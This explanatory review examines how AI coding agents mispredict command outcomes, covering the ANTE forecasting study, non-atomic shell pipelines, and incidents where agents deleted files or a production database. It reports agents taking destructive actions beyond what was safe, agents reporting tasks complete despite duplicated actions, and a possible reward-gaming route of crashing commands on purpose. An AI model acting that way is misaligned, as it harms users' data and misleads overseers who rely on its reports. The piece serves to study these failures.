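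The table of invented plans shows this pattern, but selection was probably not the only cause. Ni and colleagues also had an agent play whole games inside the language model, then replayed its orders under the real rules. The agent succeeded if it finished ten rounds with at least as many supply centres as it had at the start. Without the other players' orders, the agent succeeded more often inside the trained models than in real play, but its replayed orders succeeded far less often than orders from games played under the real rules. This comparison apparently didn't involve picking the best of several predictions, so the simulated games themselves seem to have been too easy.

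The study also includes a pure happy-path predictor, which assumes that every order succeeds. Given all the players' orders, it predicted the whole board correctly 98% of the time in rounds with little interaction between players, but 5% of the time in movement rounds, when units can block each other. The larger trained model, Qwen3-8B, scored 100% and 31%, respectively. Without the other players' orders, Qwen3-8B was right in 1.8% of movement rounds, no better than assuming that the agent's own orders succeed and the other players do nothing (1.9%).

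An agent in a terminal usually has no opponents, so hidden actions should harm its predictions less. But a package server may still be down, another program may lock a file, or a background job may fill the disk. A model that can't see these things may predict what would happen without them, which is usually success.

### Forecasts in ANTE

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained agents to write a forecast before every action and then checked it against what really happened. ANTE, published in October 2026, stands for "Anticipate, Then Execute". Its main version repairs bugs in software projects. Before each action, the agent writes three things:

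- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken
- a forecast with two parts, the test result (PASS, FAIL or NA) and whether the command will exit cleanly
- a decision to trust the forecast or abstain

NA is for actions that don't test anything, such as opening a file, and for tests with no clear result. An agent that abstains still takes the action, but waits for the real result before relying on the forecast. An agent can also trust a forecast of failure.

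A test can fail even when the command exits cleanly. For example, an agent often begins by writing a script that reproduces the bug. If the script prints "VERDICT: FAIL" and returns exit code 0, the right forecast is FAIL with a clean exit. The prompt also includes an instruction not to forecast a clean exit by default.

A forecast could help most with damage outside the code an agent is working on. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent without forecasts fixed the reported bug but broke logins for some users. It couldn't get the login tests to work, so it submitted the fix relying on its own script. Fourteen other attempts in the same evaluation ended the same way.

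#### Learning from successful repairs

Training began with 12,500 recordings of successful repairs by stronger models. Software added the forecasts afterwards from the real results, so every test forecast in these examples was correct. This taught the agent the format, but copying answers written with hindsight can't teach it to recognize when a result is hard to predict. The recordings included an abstention before every test because there was no evidence about when a forecast could be trusted.

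Every repair in the recordings succeeded, but they include 15,925 forecasts of FAIL alongside 26,751 of PASS. About 12,500 of these forecasts belong to the final submissions, nearly all of which presumably had a forecast of PASS. If so, about half of the actual tests failed, which supports the previous section's suggestion that successful demonstrations can contain many failed steps.

The agent then went through reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each bug. It received a reward for fixing the bug and a smaller reward or penalty for each decision to trust or abstain. Separately, training raised the probability the agent assigned to the result that actually occurred, which improved its forecasts.

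Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every step of an attempt the same credit. Ge and colleagues added credit for individual steps by comparing steps that had the same forecast across the eight attempts. They compared PASS and FAIL forecasts separately because trusting one may help when trusting the other doesn't. In their worked example, both trusted forecasts of PASS are wrong and both trusted forecasts of FAIL are right, so training discourages trust in PASS and encourages trust in FAIL. This could counteract happy-path bias in the agent's decisions, as long as the agent sometimes forecasts FAIL.

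### When trusting a forecast pays

Let p be the probability that a forecast is right. A correct trusted forecast earns a reward a, and a wrong one costs a·q/(1 − q), where q is a target accuracy that the researchers choose. The expected reward for trusting is

p·a − (1 − p)·a·q/(1 − q) = a·(p − q)/(1 − q)

This is positive only if p is greater than q. If there were no penalty for abstaining, the agent should trust a forecast exactly when its chance of being right is above the target.

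But abstaining has a fixed cost, k. Trusting is therefore the better choice whenever its expected reward is above −k, which means

p > q − k·(1 − q)/a

Ge and colleagues set a to 0.05, the penalty to 0.0625 and k to 0.02. The first two values make q about 56%, but because an agent also loses k by abstaining, trusting is better once the chance of being right exceeds about 38%. An agent that expects its forecast to be right 40% of the time loses 0.0175 on average by trusting it and 0.02 by abstaining, so it should trust the forecast even though the forecast is probably wrong.

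The researchers did this on purpose, so that the agent would stop abstaining before every test while its forecasts were still poor. As a result, the agent's decision to "trust" a forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the forecast is probably right.

#### Correct forecasts of a crash earn nothing

The rule has an exception for commands that exit uncleanly. A trusted forecast of an unclean exit gets a reward of 0 if it is fully correct and −0.0625 if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the forecast is fully correct, its expected reward is −0.0625·(1 − p), which is never positive. Abstaining gets −0.02, so trusting the forecast is better only if p is above 1 − 0.02/0.0625, or 68%.

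| Chance that the forecast is right | Trusting a forecast of a clean exit | Trusting a forecast of an unclean exit | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.029 | −0.044 | −0.020 |
| 40% | −0.018 | −0.038 | −0.020 |
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.025 | −0.020 |
| 80% | +0.028 | −0.013 | −0.020 |

The exception may be meant to stop agents from crashing commands on purpose to earn rewards for predicting the crash. Ge and colleagues give a similar reason for not rewarding correct forecasts of NA, since an agent can cause that result by making a test's output unreadable. But common test programs such as pytest return exit code 1 when a test fails, so correctly forecasting an ordinary test failure can also earn nothing.

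This probably doesn't directly make the agent forecast fewer crashes, because the rewards don't train the words of the forecast. A separate part of the training does that, and it treats a crash like any other result. But the rewards do train the agent's reasoning, decisions and choice of commands. They give it a reason to abstain when it expects a crash, and to prefer tests that exit cleanly whatever their result.

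### How much the forecasts helped

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports, and an agent solves one if its repair passes hidden tests. Ge and colleagues compared ANTE with agents trained on the same recordings and with matching reinforcement learning, but without forecasts. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed by models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

| Agent | 7B | 14B | 32B |
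|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts (matched baseline) | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Written summaries but no forecasts | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| Forecasts, but no rewards for trust decisions or credit for single steps | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| ANTE | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| ANTE, choosing among several commands | 28.6 | 48.6 | 57.8 |

At 32B, ANTE fixed 6.2 percentage points more bugs than the matched baseline. About half of this gain came from the forecasts and half from the rewards and credit for single steps. The standard errors were 1.1 points for ANTE and 0.6 for the baseline, so random variation in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the gap. But these standard errors come from evaluating the same trained model three times, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. At 7B, the gap was 2.8 points and ANTE's standard error was 1.7.

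A terminal agent with 9 billion parameters forecasts whether each command will return exit code 0 and whether the whole task will succeed. It solved 24.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 18.0% for its baseline.

Before reinforcement learning, writing forecasts made little difference. The 32B agent that wrote them fixed 46.4% of the bugs, and the baseline fixed 45.8%. Checking the forecasts against real results therefore seems to matter more than writing them.

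#### Choosing the command with the best forecast

The last row of the table comes from a version of the agent that uses its forecasts to choose commands. When it abstains or forecasts FAIL, it writes three alternative commands, each with its own forecast. A forecast of PASS earns 3 points, NA earns 1 and FAIL earns none. A predicted clean exit adds 1 point. The agent runs the command with the most points and keeps its original choice in a tie.

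Choosing commands by their forecasts can favor those whose forecasts are too optimistic. Ge and colleagues show that this can happen even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, because each command receives only one forecast. A command with a 50% chance of passing may get a forecast of PASS while one with a 90% chance gets FAIL, and the agent would then choose the command that is less likely to pass.

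In one of their own cases, the agent was repairing a function that wrongly accepted web addresses containing line breaks. Four candidates scored 4, 2, 1 and 0 points. The winner was to run a script that reproduced the bug, and its forecast was that the script would report PASS and exit cleanly. The script exited cleanly but reported FAIL, because the bug was still there. The mistake did no harm, since the output confirmed the bug and the agent went on to fix it. But the scoring favors a forecast of PASS even when the command is meant to show that something is broken.

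Choosing this way added 1.4 percentage points at 7B and 2.4 at 14B, but only 0.6 at 32B, which is within measurement error. At 7B it used about 31% more text than a single attempt.

### Do ANTE's errors lean toward PASS?

During reinforcement learning, the 32B agent's accuracy at forecasting test results rose from 44% to 69%. This figure combines tests that passed with tests that failed, so it doesn't show whether the errors lean toward PASS. The increase also doesn't prove that the agent got better at telling passes from failures, because more of an agent's tests pass as it learns to fix bugs. If 44% of its tests had passed at first and 69% later, an agent that always forecast PASS with a clean exit would have shown the same improvement.

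The forecasts in two cases were wrong in opposite directions. The script for web addresses failed after a forecast of PASS. In another case, before reinforcement learning, the agent forecast FAIL with an unclean exit for a test that passed cleanly, and repeated the mistake four steps later.

Better evidence comes from a test of whether the 32B agent could tell if its finished repairs had worked. Its forecasts were right for 73.2% of the attempts, with a Matthews correlation of 0.48. This measure is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guesses or, by convention, for a predictor that always gives the same answer. The agent therefore had real skill at judging its repairs.

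The two figures also allow an estimate of the lean. Assuming 57.2% of the attempts succeeded, as in the main results, only two combinations of H and F fit both figures.

| | Failed repairs recognised (H) | False alarms (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 41% | 3% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Second solution | 82% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |

In the first solution, the agent is strongly biased toward predicting success, and it predicts success for 59% of the repairs that fail. A c of about 0.2 would maximise accuracy at this failure rate, so the solution's c of 1.1 would be happy-path bias. In the second solution, the agent is slightly biased toward predicting failure and expects more than half of its repairs to fail. The first seems more likely, because an agent that expected a repair to fail would normally keep working on it instead of submitting it.

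## How a command stops halfway and what it leaves behind

ANTE's agents forecast whether each command will exit cleanly, but a command can return exit code 0 after doing only part of its work, or an error after doing all of it. Predicting what a command will leave behind requires knowing its steps and what happens to the finished ones when a later one fails.

### Why most commands are not atomic

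On Linux, renaming a file within one disk is atomic (all or nothing), so another program that looks at the folder finds either the old name or the new one. Moving the file to a different disk isn't atomic, because the `mv` command copies the contents and then deletes the original, and it can stop at any point along the way.

A database can group changes into a transaction. The changes take effect together when the transaction ends, and if something fails first, the database undoes them. Ordinary file systems offer nothing similar for a series of commands. An agent that installs a package, unpacks an archive or edits a hundred files makes many separate changes, and the early ones usually stay in place if a later one fails.

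Programmers often work around this by writing the new version of a file under a temporary name, then renaming it over the old one. This protects the old version only if the program can detect whether the new one is complete, which is harder in a shell than it sounds.

### The chance of stopping halfway

Suppose a command has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and the command stops at the first failure. The command finishes only if every step succeeds, which has probability pⁿ. It changes nothing if the first step fails, which has probability 1 − p. In all other cases it makes some of its changes but not all:

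P(some but not all) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p) = p − pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 20, the command finishes with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and stops halfway with probability 0.99 − 0.82, or about 17%. The next table gives these probabilities for other lengths with the same p.

| Steps | All finish | Some but not all | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 17.2% | 1.0% |
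| 69 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 62.4% | 1.0% |

When a 20-step command of this kind fails, it leaves some changes behind about 95% of the time. The table also suggests how a model could predict success too often even if it judges each step correctly. Each step is very likely to work, so a model that considers the steps one at a time would predict that they all succeed. But a command with 69 or more steps fails more often than it finishes.

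The steps of a real command often fail for the same reason, such as a bad network connection, so failures tend to occur in the same runs. For the same p, more runs finish and fewer stop halfway than the formula predicts.

The formula also assumes that the command stops when a step fails. If the command continues instead, nearly all failures are partial, because it makes some changes unless every step fails. The later steps may also do damage, because they rely on the results of a step that failed.

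### How a shell hides a failure

A shell is the program that reads and runs the commands in a terminal. The most common one on Linux is Bash, which by default carries on after a failed command, as Science Park Study Group's *set -euo pipefail in bash* explains. A commenter on Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* gave an example of the harm this can do:

```bash
cd /
cd $targetdir
rm -rf *
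```

The script's first line goes to the top of the file system, the second goes to a folder whose name the script has stored, and the third deletes everything in the current folder. If that folder doesn't exist, the second line fails and the shell stays at the top of the file system. The third line then starts deleting everything on the computer that the user has permission to delete.

A script normally returns the exit code of its last command. If a script fails to copy a file and then prints "Finished", it returns 0 because the printing worked.

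Pipelines hide failures in a similar way. A pipeline joins commands with the symbol `|`, so that the output of each becomes the input of the next. According to GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines*, a page of the Bash manual, a pipeline's exit code is that of its last command. An agent might run `npm install | tail -n 5` to install packages and see only the last five lines of output. If the installation fails, the pipeline still returns 0, because `tail` succeeded.

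#### A backup that loses the data

The following command is meant to back up a PostgreSQL database and then delete it:

`pg_dump db | gzip > backup.gz && dropdb db`

The `&&` runs `dropdb` only if everything before it returns 0, so it looks like a safeguard. Suppose the database has 100 tables and the 41st is damaged.

1. The shell creates an empty file called backup.gz and starts `pg_dump` and `gzip` at the same time.
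2. `pg_dump` sends the contents of the first 40 tables to `gzip`. It can't read the 41st, so it prints an error message and returns 1.
3. `gzip` reaches the end of its input. An early end looks the same as a normal one, so it finishes compressing what it received and returns 0.
4. The pipeline returns 0, the exit code of `gzip`.
5. The shell runs `dropdb`, which deletes the database and also returns 0.

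The whole command returns 0, and 60 tables are missing from the only remaining copy. Running `gzip -t` on `backup.gz` would report no error, because the file is a valid compressed copy of an incomplete dump. `pg_dump` does print an error message to the terminal, but the database may be gone by the time an agent reads it.

The same command is safe if the disk fills up while `gzip` is writing, because `gzip` itself returns an error and `dropdb` never runs. To predict the result, a model has to work out which of the two programs would fail.

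jmmv.dev (2018) describes a similar trap with the temporary-file method. A script uses `grep` and `sed` to write an edited list of users to a new file, then renames that file over the original. If `grep` can't open the original, `sed` receives nothing and returns 0, so the script replaces the list with an empty file.

#### What set -e and pipefail change

Bash has two options that catch more failures. With `set -e`, a script stops when a command returns anything other than 0. With `set -o pipefail`, a pipeline returns 0 only if all of its commands do, and otherwise returns the exit code of the last one that failed.

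`set -e` alone doesn't protect the database. It ignores failures in every command in a pipeline except the last, according to the Bash manual's definition, which Kealey (2024) quotes in part in *if source command.sh & set -e issue*. Bitbucket Pipelines, a service that builds and tests code automatically, uses `set -e` by default, but its builds can still pass when a command in a pipeline fails. Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* recommends adding `pipefail`.

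`set -e` also exempts commands before the final `&&` on a line, so the result depends on whether the backup and the deletion are joined by `&&` on one line, as in the original command, or are on separate lines without it.

| Options | One line with `&&` | Two separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | database deleted | database deleted |
| `set -e` | database deleted | database deleted |
| `pipefail` | database kept, script carries on | database deleted |
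| Both | database kept, script carries on | database kept, script stops |

With both options and a single line, the database survives but the script continues. If the next line prints "Backup finished", the script returns 0 even though the backup failed. Only the combination in the bottom right cell protects the database and also returns an error.

Science Park Study Group notes that scripts written by generative AI often start with `set -euo pipefail`, which turns on `-e` and `pipefail` and also treats undefined variables as errors. An agent that sends a single command to a terminal lacks these protections unless the agent or its software has set the options.

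A command can also return an error code when nothing went wrong. For example, `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matching text, which may be what the user hoped for. A study that checks forecasts only against exit codes would count that search as a failure and a forecast of success for the backup command as correct.

### Migrations, deployments and lost replies

A database migration is a script that changes how a database is organised. The next one replaces two columns of names with a single column:

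```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN full_name varchar(50);
UPDATE users SET full_name = concat(first_name, ' ', last_name);
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN first_name, DROP COLUMN last_name;
```

Suppose one user's full name has 60 characters. The second statement fails because the new column holds only 50, and the database undoes that statement for every user. What happens next depends on the database and on how the script runs.

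In PostgreSQL, the script can put all three statements in one transaction, so that the failure also undoes the new column. Without a transaction, the command-line program `psql` saves each statement separately and by default carries on after an error. The third statement then deletes the original names while the new column is still empty, and `psql` exits with status 0.

MySQL can't undo the first statement this way because it saves changes to a table's structure immediately, even inside a transaction. Its command-line program stops at the error by default, so the original names remain alongside an empty new column. Running the corrected script again fails at the first line because the column already exists. Recent versions of MySQL make each structural change atomic, but not a series of them. PostgreSQL can't undo every statement this way either. For example, it can't build an index "concurrently",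 meaning without blocking changes to the table, inside a transaction, and a failed attempt can leave an unusable index behind.

A deployment can succeed on some machines and fail on others. Suppose a shell loop copies a new version of a website to ten servers and can't reach the seventh. By default the loop carries on and returns the exit code of the last copy, which is 0 if the copy to the tenth server succeeds. The seventh server is left running the old version while the other nine run the new one. If the migration above has already deleted the `first_name` column, any page on the seventh server that needs it will crash, but only for visitors who reach that server.

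A command that times out may still have succeeded. Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider to create a server and waits 30 seconds for an answer. The provider creates the server after 28 seconds, but its reply gets lost. The agent gets a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. An agent that assumes the request failed may send it again and end up with two servers.

In *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported a similar mistake with ordinary commands. The agent kept retrying commands that had already worked, often when moving or renaming files, and sometimes ran them twice. The user thought this might be related to the terminal window sometimes showing no output. This mistake is the reverse of happy-path bias, but it can also leave a system in the wrong state.

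### The loss of files by Gemini CLI

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, on Windows when he lost a folder of files after what appears to have been an undetected failure. He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's published account.

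The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating the new folder first. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and treated the command as successful. It then ran

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

where `*` stands for all the files and `..` for the folder one level up. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on the desktop, and neither could the agent. The agent then wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had lost the data.

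According to Gupta, `move` renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist, so each file would have received the same new name and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. The AI Incident Database's record, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, repeats this explanation but attributes it to Gupta. Slashdot quotes a Mashable report that does the same and adds that Google did not respond to a request for comment. All of this coverage relies on Gupta's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

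The folder was missing afterwards, which strongly suggests that `mkdir` failed. Nobody has established why it failed. In a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, one commenter suggested that the agent's security restrictions blocked it from creating a folder outside the one it was working in.

The overwriting is much less certain. Windows' help text, which a user posted on CodeProject, confirms that `move` can rename a single file as it moves it. But Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't describe the behavior Gupta attributed to it. According to that page, the command asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script (a file of Windows commands). The agent may have run its commands that way, but this is only a commenter's guess.

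The commenters also disagreed about what `move *` does when the destination is missing. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name, and another wrote that it creates the missing folder. If either is right, `move *` can't have overwritten the files one after another, although separate moves of single files could have.

A commenter also pointed out that if the files had overwritten one another, one file called "anuraag_xyz project" should have remained on the desktop, but the session's output showed no such file. Gupta's explanation placed the surviving file in the original folder, which doesn't fit the `..` in the command or the agent's statement that the original folder was empty. Gupta acknowledged knowing almost nothing about the Windows command line and using AI to help write the technical analysis.

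The case is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent continued after a failed step as though it had worked, but weak evidence about how the files disappeared. If `mkdir` did fail, the agent's assumption that it had worked counts as a miss, even though no one asked the agent for a prediction. The agent could have checked by listing the folder before moving anything.

### An interrupted run in 2026

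In February 2026, an interrupted command contributed to the loss of an online course platform's production database. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers and databases from a written description and records what it has set up in a state file. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one.

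The agent ran `terraform apply`, which creates whatever is in the description but not in the state file. Without the file, Terraform started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but it had already created some of them as duplicates alongside the real platform.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it was doing this with Amazon's command-line tool, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real platform. When it couldn't finish the job with Amazon's tool, it ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. The command finished, deleting the platform's database, network and automatic backups. Amazon restored the database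 a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

The cancelled command was only one of the events that led to this outcome. Letting it finish would have created more duplicates to delete. The missing state file caused the duplicates, and the later swap of state files made the cleanup disastrous. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes the disaster to a setup mistake on the new laptop and doesn't mention the cancelled command. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* treats the case as one of improper supervision.

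Still, the cancelled command made the cleanup harder, because someone first had to work out which resources it had created. `terraform destroy` also shows a limit of predicting exit codes, since a correct forecast that it would finish cleanly would not have helped Grigorev.

An undated report on Cursor's forum, *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, describes another cleanup that went wrong. An agent tried to delete a program it had downloaded, but the program was still running and Windows had locked its files. The agent tried again with a stronger command and misplaced the quotation marks around the folder's name, so the command applied to the whole drive. The user lost about 80 GB. The second deletion was also partial and left behind folders that running programs were using.

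### Failures that surface later

The locked files produced an error immediately, while the incomplete backup would go unnoticed until someone tried to restore it. Showing an agent each command's result helps with the first kind of failure but not necessarily with the second.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured this difference in a simulated kitchen. Language models had to turn 100 recipes into plans made of simple actions, such as picking up a knife or switching on the stove. A program then carried out each plan and counted two kinds of failure. An immediate failure blocks an action, for example when the plan calls for chopping before picking up the knife. A latent failure blocks nothing but spoils the result, for example when the plan cuts raw chicken and then salad on the same unwashed board, which no later step can undo.

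The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. In the first and last rows, the model wrote the whole plan in advance. In the two middle rows, it received an update from the simulated kitchen after each action.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Updates after each action (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
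| Updates after each action (Inner Monologue) | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| Predicting and checking each action's effects | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

The updates nearly eliminated immediate failures but increased latent failures by over 70%, so the share of plans without any failure hardly changed. Lu and colleagues explain that the updates contain no sign of latent failures, and that the extra actions a model takes while correcting its plan create more chances for them.

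Terminal failures differ from kitchen hazards because a failed command often prints a message even when its exit code is lost. But an agent that sees only exit codes is in much the same position as a model that learns only whether each action worked. It would receive a 0 from the backup command and continue to the next step.

The method in the last row required the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for blocked actions and hazards, and revise the action if it found any. Lu and colleagues also tested the parts separately. Tracking the kitchen's state reduced immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at 1.13. Checking for hazards reduced latent failures to 0.55 but left immediate ones at 1.57. Predicting the next state was therefore not enough to prevent latent failures unless the model also checked that state for hazards. For the backup command,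 the equivalent check would be to ask what backup.gz would contain if `pg_dump` stopped early.

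## What agents do after a partial failure

When a call returns an error or nothing, an agent can retry it, continue with the next step, undo what the call may have done, or inspect the system to find out what happened. The first three are safe only if the agent guesses right about what the call did. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice and gets no reply.

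| Next step | The payment went through | The payment never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | two payments | one payment |
| Continue | one payment | no payment |
| Refund | money returned | refund of money nobody paid |

If the agent continues without the payment, it may close the order and ship goods that nobody has paid for. Every later step then depends on the missing payment.

After a partial failure, only an agent that continues is predicting success. An agent that repeats a payment is acting as if the first one failed, so a double payment results from a false alarm rather than a missed failure. Duplicates are the damage researchers have measured most, but they aren't in themselves evidence of happy-path bias.

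### How often a recovery does harm

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), Trofimov and Novikov measured what happens after naturally occurring failures. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated apps, such as those for shopping, mail and payments. One block of code might put a product in the shopping cart, save a delivery address and then order it. If the order fails, the first two changes stay in place. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs the new version.

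In 13,988 runs, the researchers found about 1,900 failed code blocks that seemed to have changed something before the failing line. In 71% of these cases, the agent's new code included the same changes again.

To see how much harm this did, they drew 100 cases from models released before 2025 and 100 from newer ones. They replayed each case and copied the apps' databases before the failed block, right after it, and at the end of the run. In 145 cases the first two copies differed, which confirmed that the block had made some of its changes. The copies covered the mail, file and payment apps only partly, and 136 of the 145 confirmed cases come from the shopping app.

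An action after the failure counted as harmful if it changed something in a way the task didn't allow. Buying the wrong product counted as harmful, for example, but swapping a product in the cart did not. Two language models labelled each case separately and agreed on 169 of the 200. One researcher reviewed the disagreements and all the harmful cases.

| Model | Harmful recoveries, of confirmed cases | Repeated a change | Deleted user data | Made a wrong new change |
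|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11 of 77 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 24 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four others | 2 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 30 of 143 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

The table leaves out two cases in which the researchers couldn't determine the harm. Overall, 21% of recoveries were harmful, but the share was higher for models from before 2025 (30%, against 15% for newer ones), which also produced most of the failed blocks. Weighting for this gives 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 34%. In all 30 harmful cases, the violation was still there at the end of the run.

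Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the partial failure caused all of this harm. In one case GPT-OSS 20B saved an address with the text of a message in place of the street, and a model could make that mistake without any earlier failure. A comparison with runs in which nothing failed would show how much harm the failures added. Only 9 of the 200 cases come from models released in 2026, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

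The repeated changes are the clearest result. The apps recorded what the failed block had done, so an agent could usually have checked. An agent that runs everything again seems to assume that the block was atomic, so that its failure left nothing changed. This is nearly the opposite of assuming that every step succeeded, but it still leaves the user with two orders.

### When the first request is still on its way

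Newer models are much better at checking what happened after a partial failure. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave nine models tasks such as billing customers or announcing a release, using six simulated services. Most of the 25,930 runs included a staged fault, and a hidden record showed every change the services made. Nearly all the tasks included an instruction to do each action exactly once.

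The next table shows how often agents duplicated an action. The stronger group has six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the weaker group has two, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

| What happened | What the agent saw | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action worked, but the reply got lost | timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action worked, but the server reported an error | error 500 | 8% | 47% |
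| The action took effect 90 seconds later | timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | success | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the stronger models nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before they repeated it. This prevents a duplicate if the action has already happened, but if the first request is still on its way, the agent finds nothing, sends the request again, and both take effect.

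All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were waiting for a slow search index to catch up. They counted the delay from the error, but they should have counted it from when the request would take effect, which was unknown.

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this. If a request never arrives, an agent that always finishes its task must send it again at some point, say within 10 minutes. If the request is instead only slow and takes effect after 20 minutes, the agent sees exactly the same thing for the first 10 minutes, so it sends the request again and causes a duplicate. Avoiding this is possible only by knowing the longest possible delay, giving up on finishing without help, or making it harmless to repeat the request.

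The models did differ on slow requests, of which GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% and Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. Agents that never sent the request again had duplicates in only 1% of 84 runs, but not resending leaves the task unfinished if the request was actually lost.

The stronger models duplicated fewer actions on a service that offered no way to look up past actions (13%) than on services that did (28–31% of non-repeatable actions). They asked a simulated human operator in 87% of cases when they had no lookup, but trusted the empty result when a lookup was available.

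### Expecting success or lacking information

Most duplicate actions by the stronger models come from missing information. Li compared pairs of runs in which the agent saw the same timeout, but the action had taken effect in only one of them. The agents' first steps matched in 87% of these pairs, about as often as in two runs of the same situation (82%). An agent can't tell the two cases apart from identical evidence (d′ = 0), so any preference for one answer is bias. The stronger models usually checked first, which shows no obvious bias either way.

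Missing information doesn't explain all the duplicates. Li also removed the instruction to do each action exactly once. For faults where agents could check whether the action had gone through, the duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51% among weaker models and from 4% to 7% among stronger ones. The agents could still get the same information, so the extra duplicates must come from not checking.

The agents' final reports come closest to showing happy-path bias. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. An agent that resent a payment after a timeout has reason to mention it. But these figures also include runs where the network delivered a request twice and the agent saw only a success message, so it had no reason to suspect a duplicate.

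*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, also traced many failures to interfaces that returned only part of the underlying data. Relatively few came from agents that misread a result (5 cases) or wrongly declared success (4). The audit covers a small selection of failures, so it can't give general rates.

Tool descriptions rarely supply the missing information. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that servers offer through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard has four yes-or-no labels, including one that marks a tool as safe to call twice, but none describes how to check whether a call worked or how to reverse it. 26% of the tools had no labels, or 47% when excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools.

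Sometimes the missing fact is about the combined effect of several calls. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the trip is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. The correct prediction for each booking call would have been "success". The researchers list eight patterns like this, from duplicated actions to outsiders who react to something the agent later withdraws, but they don't measure how often each occurs.

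None of these studies asked agents what they thought had happened. Li's setup could easily be extended to ask the agent, right after the timeout, for the probability that the action took effect. The answers would show whether agents tend to assume success or failure when they have no evidence for either.

### Checking before a retry

One remedy is to take the decision to retry away from the model. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a wrapper, a layer of ordinary software, between the agent and its tools. It deals with four kinds of failure:

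- a timeout after the request has gone out
- a change that has happened but isn't visible yet
- an operation that made only some of its changes
- a conflict with a change that another program made in the meantime

The wrapper depends on a check written for each type of action. For an invoice, the check is that the row exists and has the right invoice number and the right amount. Looking only for the row would mistake a half-written invoice for a finished one. A call then goes like this:

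1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key, a label that identifies this particular action. A service that supports keys carries out each key only once and answers repeats with the original result.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the reply is unclear, the wrapper waits a moment and runs the check, which only reads and changes nothing.
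4. If the check shows that the action worked, the wrapper reports success without sending anything again.
5. If the check shows that it didn't work, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key.
6. If the check can't tell, the wrapper waits and tries again until it reaches its limit, then reports failure.

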